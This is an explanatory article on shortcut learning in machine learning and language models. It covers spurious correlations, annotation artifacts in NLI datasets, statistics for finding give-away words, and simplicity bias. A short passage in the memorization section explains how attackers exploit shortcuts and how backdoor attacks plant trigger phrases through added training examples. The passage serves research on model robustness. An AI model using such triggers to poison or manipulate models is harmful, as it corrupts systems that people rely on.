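# Shortcut learning in language models and the limits of word-level explanations

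## What shortcut learning is and why it makes models unreliable

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model learns a rule that gives right answers on its training data and similar data, but for the wrong reason, so the answers go wrong when conditions change. It affects image classifiers, medical systems and language models. Examples in large language models include preferring option A in multiple-choice questions and agreeing with the user (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*).

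In an invented example of shortcut learning, a developer trains a classifier to sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative, using 1,000 correctly labeled reviews. In 450 of them, a happy customer mentions food. In another 450, an unhappy customer complains about the wait or the noise and doesn't mention food. The last 100 reverse this pattern, with 50 from customers who disliked the food and 50 from happy customers who wrote only about the view or the staff. The classifier learns to label a review positive if it mentions food and negative if it doesn't. The table compares it with a second classifier, which bases its labels on the customer's opinion but gets one review in ten wrong.

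| Group | Reviews | Food rule correct | Opinion classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, positive | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| No food, negative | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Food, negative | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| No food, positive | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

The link between food and praise is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the dataset but isn't part of the task, which is to tell whether the customer was pleased. The food rule is a *shortcut*, a learned decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and feature where it does worst. Here it is 0% for the food rule and 90% for the opinion classifier.

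If the four groups were equal in size, with 250 reviews each, the opinion classifier would still score 90%, but the food rule would drop to 50%, no better than chance. The rule's accuracy is the share of reviews that follow the pattern, so it could fall to 10% in a town where people write about food mainly to complain.

A difference of this kind between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a *distribution shift*. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) write the usual assumption of machine learning as $P_{train}(X,Y) = P_{test}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the text and $Y$ is the label. A shift occurs whenever this equality fails. Matton and colleagues work with a narrower kind of shift, in which only the link between the label and the shortcut feature changes. In the example, the share of positive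 reviews that mention food falls from 90% to 50%, while customers are pleased just as often and express it in the same way. Data in real deployments usually changes in other ways too, but changing only this link isolates the harm the shortcut causes.

### Why an ordinary test misses it

The usual check is to hold back a random sample of the labelled data, train the model on the rest and score it on the sample. If the developer holds back 200 of the 1,000 reviews, about 180 of them will follow the pattern, so the food rule will score about 90%. The exceptions, roughly ten of each kind, are too few to lower the score much.

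The same thing happens with real data. In natural language inference (NLI), a model gets two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral to it. "A man is eating noodles" entails "Someone is eating", contradicts "Nobody is eating", and is neutral to "The man is waiting for a friend". In MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset, negation words such as "nobody" and "never" appear disproportionately often in contradictions. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided the dataset into six groups, one for each label with and without a negation word. They then *fine-tuned* BERT, a language model from Google, by training it further on this task. It scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. BERT is now a historical model, but the 17-point gap illustrates how an average can hide much weaker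 performance on one group.

Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut when few test examples expose it. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that only 886 of the 123,712 test pairs in MultiNLI combine entailment with a negation word. A model could get all of them wrong and lose only about 0.7 percentage points of average accuracy.

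Worst-group accuracy can reveal a shortcut only if the developer knows how to divide the data. Splitting the restaurant reviews by length, for example, would not show whether the model relies on mentions of food. And without the 100 exceptions, there would be no group to score. Definitions of spurious correlation differ on whether such exceptions are required. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires the spurious attribute to occur with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that a perfect correlation can still be spurious. The objection seems right. If the data had no exceptions, mentioning food would still not be part of the task, and the shortcut would only be harder to detect.

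### Clever Hans and a common name

The standard comparison for shortcut learning is Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans in the early 1900s. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a vet and a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under different conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst worked out that people tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when they reached it, and that Hans stopped tapping at this cue. Pfungst had to remove the cue to show that Hans relied on it, because more sums of the same kind would never have revealed this.

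Machine learning researchers had described many such cases under different names, including "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped them under the name "shortcut learning". Its examples include image classifiers that failed to recognize cows away from grassland. Another example is a pneumonia detector that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and did well by combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The language model BERT could beat chance at picking the correct line of argument by detecting the word "not".

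Geirhos and colleagues also classified the rules a model might learn by where they fail. Some rules do not fit the training data. Others fit it but fail on fresh samples from the same source, which is *overfitting*. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use location, so it did very well on new pictures laid out the same way but no better than random guessing once the positions changed.

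A model could have classified the original pictures correctly using at least three rules, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Its score on similar pictures can't show which rule it uses. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended feature, because that choice depends on what people want the model to do. Similarly, if the developer had wanted to find reviews that discuss the menu, mentions of food would have been the relevant feature and the customer's mood would have been spurious.

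### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes spurious correlations, which are properties of the data, from shortcuts, which appear only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. A model can therefore be trained on a dataset that contains a spurious correlation and not use it. *Reliance* on a feature means that the feature changes the model's output.

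How strongly food mentions are associated with positive labels in the data is separate from how much a model relies on them. Among the 1,000 reviews, the odds of a positive label are 9 to 1 if the review mentions food and 1 to 9 if it does not. The ratio of these odds, the *odds ratio*, is 81. We can compute it without training a model. To measure reliance, we change only whether a review mentions food and observe how the model's output changes.

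Matton and colleagues derive how far the output should move for a classifier that reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly, provided that within each label the shortcut feature is independent of the content that matters:

$$\operatorname{logit} M(x) = \operatorname{logit} f^*(x) + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log \frac{P_{train}(s \mid Y=1)}{P_{train}(s \mid Y=0)}$$

Here $M(x)$ is the classifier's probability that the review is positive, $f^*(x)$ is the probability that the opinion alone would justify, $s$ is the shortcut feature (food or no food), and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. In the example, 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones mention food, so a mention multiplies the odds by nine and its absence divides them by nine. Suppose the opinion in a lukewarm review suggests a 30% chance of being positive, or odds of 3 to 7. If the review mentions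 food, the odds become 27 to 7 and the classifier gives 79%. If it expresses the same opinion without mentioning food, the odds become 3 to 63 and the classifier gives less than 5%.

So reliance is a matter of degree, and a model can judge opinions quite well while still relying on food. This reliance even helps on data like the training data, where food is informative. A classifier that ignored food would give 30% both times, even if it had trained on the same reviews with the same odds ratio of 81.

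Models trained on the same task data can rely on different patterns in it. In MultiNLI, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, but Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this association alone does not show whether BERT uses the word. To test for reliance, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences the same, then compared the classifier's probabilities before and after. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested, while RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same task data, relied on six. For sentiment classification, they found patterns in the data but no reliance on any of them.

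The test can also run in the other direction. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) adds the spurious signal to inputs that lack it and records the probability that the model then assigns to the class associated with that signal.

Researchers often treat weaker evidence as proof that a model relies on a shortcut. A high error rate on complaints about food suggests a food shortcut, but those reviews may also be longer or more sarcastic, which could explain the errors. Ravuru and Srivastava use such error patterns only to identify possible shortcuts, then use the edited texts to decide whether the model relies on them. Similar caution applies to a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If a probe can recover "mentions food" from the activations,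 the model contains that information, but its output may not depend on it.

### Memorization and adversarial attacks

Memorization means getting training examples right by their individual details. For example, a classifier might link one review to its label through a misspelling or a waiter's name. Memorized details don't help with new reviews, even from the same source, whereas a shortcut works on those reviews and fails only when the data distribution shifts.

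In practice, shortcut learning and memorization work together. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated almost exactly the restaurant case. Their data had a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 50% in testing, and a slower-to-learn feature that determined the label. When the examples had no individual noise, the model learned the spurious feature first, kept making errors on the exceptions, and eventually moved to the true feature. When each example had its own noise, the model used that noise to memorize the exceptions. The training error then fell to zero, which removed any pressure to learn the true feature.

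Perfect training scores are therefore little evidence that a model is reliable. The BERT model that scored 65.7% on its worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' tests had scored 99.9% on its worst group in training. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) examined whether a few neurons store the exceptions in an image classifier for land birds and water birds. Switching off three or fewer neurons changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on birds against the unusual background, and by about 2 points at most on the rest. The results fit this idea, though the network classified fewer than half of the land birds on water correctly even in training.

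Someone has to design an adversarial attack, but a shortcut failure can occur on ordinary input, such as a customer's comment that the soup was cold. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents an attack as a change from $(X, Y)$ to $(X+\delta, Y)$, where the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input and the right answer stays the same.

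Attackers can exploit shortcuts. Anyone who knows the food rule can get a complaint classified as positive by adding "We had the pasta". In a *backdoor attack*, an attacker creates a shortcut by adding training examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with a chosen label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats this as a deliberately planted spurious correlation and suggests that methods for finding backdoors may also find accidental shortcuts.

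### Words, form and concepts

Shortcuts in text can rely on features at three levels. A *lexical feature* is the presence of a particular word or phrase, like "never" in NLI. A *structural feature* is a property of form, such as word order, length or layout. For example, Du and colleagues describe reading-comprehension models that rely on the word overlap between a question and a passage instead of comprehending the text. A *concept* is a meaning that many different wordings can express. For example, "the ramen was worth the queue" and "my lamb arrived cold" both mention food but have no words in common.

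Concept shortcuts can arise without any training on the task. In *in-context learning*, a language model does a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt in which the sentences that name cities are negative and the ones that name countries are positive. Given a new sentence about a different city, the model may call it negative. That city's name appears nowhere in the prompt, so no individual word can be responsible.

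This makes even the correlation harder to establish. A program can count the word "never" exactly, but counting mentions of the concept "food" requires judging meaning, and most datasets don't label concepts. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to label every sentence twice and discarded examples where the two runs disagreed, which left in any mistake that GPT-3.5 made both times.

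## How words in a dataset come to give away the label

Negation words often appear with contradiction in MultiNLI because of how people wrote the dataset. For both MultiNLI and its predecessor, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), paid online workers read a sentence, the *premise*, and wrote three *hypotheses*: one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. SNLI has about 550,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, and its premises are captions of Flickr photos.

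Someone who has to write many false sentences quickly will settle on a few methods that always work. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred several of these methods from the words that workers used. Adding "not" or "nobody" contradicts most captions. So does saying that the people are asleep, since a sleeping person can't be doing what the caption describes. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. To write a true sentence, workers made the caption vaguer, for example by changing "guitar" to "instrument". To write one that might be true, they added a detail the photo couldn't confirm, such as a reason for someone's actions. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns *annotation artifacts*.

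The instructions probably contributed too. SNLI's guidelines used a caption about two dogs running through a field, and the sample true sentence was "There are animals outdoors." In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

Words can give away the label even when every label is correct. A hypothesis about a sleeping man does contradict a caption about a man surfing, but sleeping people appear much more often in contradictions than in other examples.

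### Predicting the label from one sentence

The right label for an NLI hypothesis depends on the premise. "Nobody is eating" contradicts some premises and follows from others. A classifier given only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than always choosing the most common label, unless the hypotheses contain cues to the right label.

Gururangan and colleagues trained such a classifier with fastText, a simple tool that represents a text by its words and word pairs. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

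Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test at about the same time on ten datasets, using a neural network that reads the words in order. The network scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The relative gain was largest on SNLI, where it doubled the score, and on MultiNLI, where it added more than half. These are the only two of the ten in which people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. The network gained nothing on MPE, which uses Flickr captions as SNLI does but had people label ready-made hypotheses. This suggests that the cues come from the writing and not from the photos, but the network also had much less to learn from on MPE, which has only about 10,000 pairs.

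A network can score well without the premise by using general knowledge or grammar rather than word cues. On SPR, a dataset of statements about the people and things in a sentence, the network scored 86.6%, while always choosing the most common label would score 65.4%. Some of those statements can be judged from general knowledge alone, for example that experts are sentient and a campaign isn't. In another dataset, FN+, the hypotheses are copies of the premise with a word replaced, and bad replacements often broke the grammar. Poliak and colleagues checked 50 non-entailed and 50 entailed hypotheses that the network had labeled correctly, and found that 20% of the non-entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 88% of the entailed ones.

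Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full NLI models benefit from the same cues by splitting the SNLI test set into pairs that fastText got right and pairs that it got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap is good evidence that the overall score overstated the model's ability, but weaker evidence that it relied on artifacts, since the pairs that fastText got wrong may be harder for other reasons.

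Replacing the workers with language models made the problem worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, three models from 2023. When they fine-tuned BERT to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, it scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written datasets and 72% on SNLI. The models' writing was even less varied than the workers'. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the GPT-4 dataset, nearly always in contradictions. A simple classifier limited to ten words scored above 60% on each machine-written dataset, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

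Similar cues exist outside NLI. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) examines a dataset where a model must choose which of two statements supports an argument. It reports that "not" appears in just one of the two statements in 64% of cases, and that choosing this statement is right 61% of the time. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that classifiers based on single words and word pairs can predict answers in benchmarks for large language models.

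### Three statistics for finding the words

Researchers find give-away words by counting how often each word occurs with each label. For example, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) published the counts for "nobody" in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. Of SNLI's 549,367 training pairs, 2,381 contain the word, and 2,368 of these are contradictions. The calculations below assume that exactly a third of all pairs are contradictions, which is very nearly true.

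*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares how often a word $w$ and a label $y$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w,y) = \log \frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

For "nobody" and contradiction, $p(y \mid w)$ is 2,368/2,381, or 0.995, and $p(y)$ is 0.333. The PMI is $\log(0.995/0.333) = 1.09$, using natural logarithms. A word that occurs only in contradictions would have the highest possible value here, $\log 3 = 1.10$.

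A word that occurs only once in the dataset, in a contradiction, reaches that maximum, so ranking words by plain PMI puts chance occurrences at the top. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the counts to correct for this. If we add 100 to a word's count for each label, the PMI of "nobody" falls only to 1.02, while the PMI of the word seen once falls to 0.007.

The odds ratio works for a word as it did for mentions of food. If $a$ contradictions and $b$ other pairs contain the word, and $c$ contradictions and $d$ other pairs don't, then

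$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{2{,}368/13}{180{,}754/366{,}232} \approx 369$$

Unlike PMI, the odds ratio has no ceiling, so it separates strong cues from near-perfect ones. If only 90% of the pairs with "nobody" were contradictions, the word's PMI would still be 0.99, but its odds ratio would be about 18. Like unsmoothed PMI, the odds ratio doesn't account for how much data it is based on.

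Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a *z-test*, which measures how surprising a word's counts would be if the word had no connection with the label:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of the word's $n$ occurrences that have the label, and $p_0$ is the share we would expect by chance, which is 1/3 in SNLI. For "nobody", the numerator is $0.995 - 0.333 = 0.661$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.222/2{,}381} = 0.0097$, so $z$ is about 68. Testing thousands of words will turn up some high values by luck, so Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, which is a $z$ of about 5 for SNLI's 28,000 distinct words.

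The table adds two invented words to show how the statistics differ.

| Word | Pairs with the word | Share that are contradictions | PMI | Odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 2,381 | 99.5% | 1.09 | 369 | 68 |
| Invented rare word | 1 | 100% | 1.10 | infinite | 1.4 |
| Invented common word | 100,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 1.16 | 17.9 |

The z-test correctly does not flag the rare word, but it does flag the common word, which PMI and the odds ratio would both rank near the bottom. Real words show the same pattern. In SNLI, the two words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label are "for" and "to". But a high $z$ means only that the link between word and label is unlikely to be chance. The common word would hardly help anyone guess the label, so it makes sense to look at the odds ratio too. The test also works for other features. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations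 in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) applies it to word pairs, sentence length and the overlap between the two sentences.

Gardner and colleagues also explain why collecting more data doesn't help. They imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels, but throws away a fraction $r$ of those that combine a certain word with the less expected label. The expected label then accounts for $1/(2-r)$ of the remaining examples that contain the word. If the writer throws away half of these less expected examples, that share is 67% instead of 50%, however many examples the writer produces. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the results look similar to those of real writers, not that people write this way.

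To test whether models rely on such words, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. For contradiction, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ with 50 that had a low $z$. ALBERT gave contradiction 12.5 percentage points more probability on the high-$z$ words. The same comparison gave a difference of 14.7 points for entailment and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very different from real ones, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the model treats the same words in a sentence. Wording still strongly influences newer models internally. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often represent a sentence as closer to one that shares its words than to a paraphrase.

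### Telling "Spielberg" from "wonderful"

A list of words that predict the label mixes words that express it with words that only happen to occur alongside it in the dataset. In film reviews, "Spielberg" and "wonderful" both go with praise, but only "wonderful" expresses it. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a second classifier to separate the two kinds of word.

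They started with an ordinary classifier that gives each word a weight, and took the words with the largest weights. For every sentence containing such a word, they looked for the most similar context in the data that didn't contain it. They measured similarity with BERT, using up to five words on either side. They then estimated the word's *treatment effect*, meaning how much its presence changes the label:

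$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \,\ni\, w} (y_s - y_{s^*})$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences $s$ that contain the word, $s^*$ is the closest match to $s$, and $y$ is $1$ for a positive sentence and $-1$ for a negative one. In one match, "refreshing" in a positive sentence lines up with "rare" in a negative one, which adds $1-(-1)=2$ to the sum. In another, "under the direction of Spielberg" lines up with "under the direction of Kevin", and the pair adds 0 because both sentences are positive.

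Good matches are often missing, so $\tau_w$ is unreliable by itself. Wang and Culotta therefore also gave the second classifier information such as how similar the matches were and the effect among the five closest. They trained it on 113 to 264 words per dataset that people had marked as spurious or genuine. The four datasets covered film reviews, Kindle book reviews, toxic comments on Wikipedia and toxic tweets.

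The classifier ranked a random spurious word as more suspect than a random genuine one between 66% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When trained on one dataset and used on the other dataset for the same task, it did so 70% to 74% of the time. So people might not have to mark words again for each new dataset, though the classifier makes too many mistakes to be used without human review.

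Wang and Culotta then removed the most suspect words from the original classifier. They tested it on sentences where a spurious word suggests the wrong label, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg. Performance on these sentences rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and toxic comments, and by up to 30 for Kindle reviews and toxic tweets. Performance fell by about 20 points on review sentences where the spurious word suggests the correct label. There were more of these sentences, so the overall score also fell.

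This repair suits a classifier with a separate weight for each word. A language model has no such weight to delete.

### Which correlations are spurious?

Wang and Culotta relied on people to decide which words were spurious. Gardner and colleagues argue that nobody needs to decide this for a task that requires understanding language, because every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in such a task. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which each feature, taken alone, leaves all labels equally likely. With two labels, this means $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $x_i$, even "amazing" in a film review.

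Gardner and colleagues reason that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader takes this into account. If 90% of the reviews containing it are positive, that figure reflects how often reviewers negate it or use it sarcastically, which could differ between websites. Gardner and colleagues accept that a developer who only wants accurate labels should use the correlation, but their claim is about building and testing machines that understand language.

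Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this puts very different correlations in one category. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both predict praise. In "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't affect the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein would remove the correlation with "pizza", because the label doesn't depend on that word.

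He uses a toy grammar to show how demanding the competency condition is. It generates sentences such as "the pizza was great" and "the pizza wasn't great". If reviewers use negation in 10% of their verdicts, whether or not they are pleased, negation is uninformative about the label, but 90% of the sentences with "great" are positive. To lower that to 50% while keeping negation uninformative, reviewers would have to negate half of their verdicts. Even then, changing "great" to "disappointing" would still reverse a sentence's sentiment. So a word that affects the label can be uninformative in the data, and a word like "pizza" can be informative without affecting the label.

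Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this difference into two quantities. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that the label would change if we replaced the feature in a text that has it. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question:

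$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\, Y = y\big)$$

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\, Y \neq y\big)$$

$Y(\cdot)$ is the label the text would have after the change. A director's name has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS), so a model should ignore it as irrelevant. Negation in NLI has a high PN and a low PS, so a model needs it but can't determine the label from it alone. Joshi and colleagues call both kinds of feature spurious because both have low sufficiency, and they admit that on a strict reading this would make almost every feature in language spurious. They therefore agree with Gardner and colleagues about much of the vocabulary, but disagree about what a model should do with it.

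Their experiments compared an irrelevant feature with one the task needs. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some MultiNLI hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. The needed feature was word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, since replacing a shared word often changes the label. They then used a standard method to erase each feature from RoBERTa's internal representations. Erasing "!!" hardly affected the model's accuracy on the task, while erasing word overlap reduced it sharply.

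Making every word uninformative also faces a practical objection. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the dataset passes the competency test. But a model could memorize the word pairs, and would then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". If the word pairs were balanced too, the model would have nothing to learn from.

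Serrano and colleagues found this problem in real data. They reweighted SNLI's training pairs to even out the labels for 3,866 words. The average deviation from an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040. But in a sample of 200 word pairs, the deviation from the overall label shares rose from 0.059 to 0.122. RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted data still did better when a word appeared with its usual label than when it didn't.

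### "Excellent" in a film review and "not" in NLI

In the one-line review "An excellent film", the label depends on "excellent", and replacing that word with "dull" makes the review negative. Under the competency condition, half of all reviews containing "excellent" would have to be negative, which is not how people write reviews. The warning behind the condition is still sound, because the word isn't enough to determine the label. "An excellent cast wasted on a feeble script" is a complaint, and a model that relies on "excellent" alone will get it wrong. The word isn't always necessary either, since replacing one "excellent" in a long review full of praise would rarely change the label. This case better fits the views of Eisenstein and of Joshi and colleagues that the model should use the word together with the words around it.

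The competency condition is more reasonable for "not" in NLI. The premise "A man is eating noodles" contradicts the hypothesis "The man is not eating" but entails "The man is not asleep". Nothing about the task makes "not" a sign of contradiction without the premise, so an uneven split of "not" between the labels is a good reason to suspect the writers' habits. Asking writers for more entailed and neutral sentences with "not" would be a sensible response.

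But the condition doesn't determine how a model should treat the word. Without "not", the first hypothesis would be entailed and the second would be a contradiction, so a model that ignored the word would get both wrong. A model that had learned the writers' habit would label both as contradictions. The correlation created by the habit is spurious because the habit, unlike the meaning of "not", isn't part of the task. A repair has to stop the model from relying on the habit while leaving it able to use the word.

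## Why training settles on one predictive feature over another

Suppose the developer removes the 100 exceptions from the restaurant reviews. In the remaining 900, every happy customer mentions food and no unhappy customer does. A rule based on food and a rule based on opinion now both label every review correctly, so the data gives no reason to prefer either. How the classifier labels a new complaint about cold soup will depend on the model and how the developer trained it.

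When two features predict the label equally well, models rarely weigh them equally. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes image classifiers trained on pictures in which two features, such as shape and color, each predicted the label perfectly. Probes could then recover one feature from the networks' activations much more easily than the other. In AlexNet, color was easier to recover than shape, and in some layers shape was harder to recover than in an untrained network.

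### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules even when more complex ones would work as well or better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two labels using that feature. If all positive examples have a value above zero and all negative ones a value below, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

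In one experiment, each example consisted of 50 numbers, one simple feature and 49 banded ones, and each number predicted the label perfectly. After training, the researchers shuffled the simple feature among the examples, which broke its link with the label, and the network did no better than chance. Shuffling all 49 banded features made no difference to its accuracy. The network also did not use the banded features when the simple one was noisy and could give at most 95% accuracy, although any of the banded features would have given 100%.

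Nobody can count the straight pieces in a concept like "food". Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a more general measure, which is how many bits it takes to write down a rule and then correct its mistakes:

$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

The theory predicts that training selects the rule $p$ with the lowest total $L(p) + N D(p)$, where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed per label because of the rule's errors.

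Suppose the food rule takes 200 bits to describe and the opinion rule takes 2,000. The food rule is right 90% of the time, so encoding the labels takes another 0.47 bits each, while a perfect opinion rule needs no extra bits. For the original 1,000 reviews, the food rule needs about 670 bits in total, far fewer than the opinion rule's 2,000. The opinion rule needs fewer bits only above about 3,800 reviews. But if the data has no exceptions to the food rule, neither rule makes errors, so the food rule needs fewer bits however many reviews the developer collects.

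This qualifies Gardner and colleagues' point that a larger dataset doesn't remove a bias, because a larger dataset contains more exceptions, which increase the penalty for relying on the shortcut. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits with misleading colors, and the features that networks used changed with the amount of data as predicted. The theory also predicts a risk from too much data, since with enough examples a network can learn complex cues to where each example came from, such as watermarks, and these may fail on data from a new source.

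The same bias affects language models. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that a model can often predict a text from memorized phrases, sentence templates, style or topic. A low training loss may therefore mean only that the model learned to use the easiest of these.

### Gradient starvation

*Gradient starvation* is one explanation for simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simpler rule. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change to it would reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. Once one feature has made the loss small, other features can reduce it only slightly further, so their weights almost stop changing.

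A model with two weights shows this. Let $y$ be $1$ for a positive review and $-1$ for a negative one. Food and opinion both match the label perfectly, but the food signal is three times as large, so the model receives $3y$ for food and $y$ for opinion. It multiplies these by the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, both of which start at zero. The *margin*, or log-odds of the right label, is then $m = 3w_1 + w_2$. With the usual logistic loss and learning rate $\eta$, each training step changes the weights by

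$$\Delta w_1 = 3\,\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big), \qquad \Delta w_2 = \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the probability that the model gives to the right label. Both updates contain $1-\sigma(m)$, the probability it gives to the wrong one. This falls from 50% at the start to 1% when the model is 99% confident, so by then the opinion weight is growing at a fiftieth of its initial speed.

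When the model reaches 99% confidence, the margin is 4.6. Since $w_1$ grows three times as fast as $w_2$ and multiplies a signal three times as large, food contributes nine times as much to the margin as opinion, or 4.14 against 0.46. If the model had received only the opinion signal, the opinion weight would have reached about 2.2 in the same training time. On a complaint about food, the two contributions have opposite signs, and the model assigns the right label a probability of only 2.5%. Further training doesn't fix this, because the ratio stays at nine to one.

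*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples, under simplifying assumptions that make the network behave almost like a linear model.

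It also gives a demonstration with points on a plane. At first, no straight line separated the two classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the points were shifted slightly, a vertical line could separate the classes by a narrow gap. The network then used only the horizontal axis, even though the curved boundary would have left more room for error. Longer training and several standard changes to the training method did not restore the curved boundary.

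### Predictive features and available features

The two-weight model relied on the food signal because it was larger, not because it was more accurate. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Predictivity depends only on the data, but availability also depends on the model.

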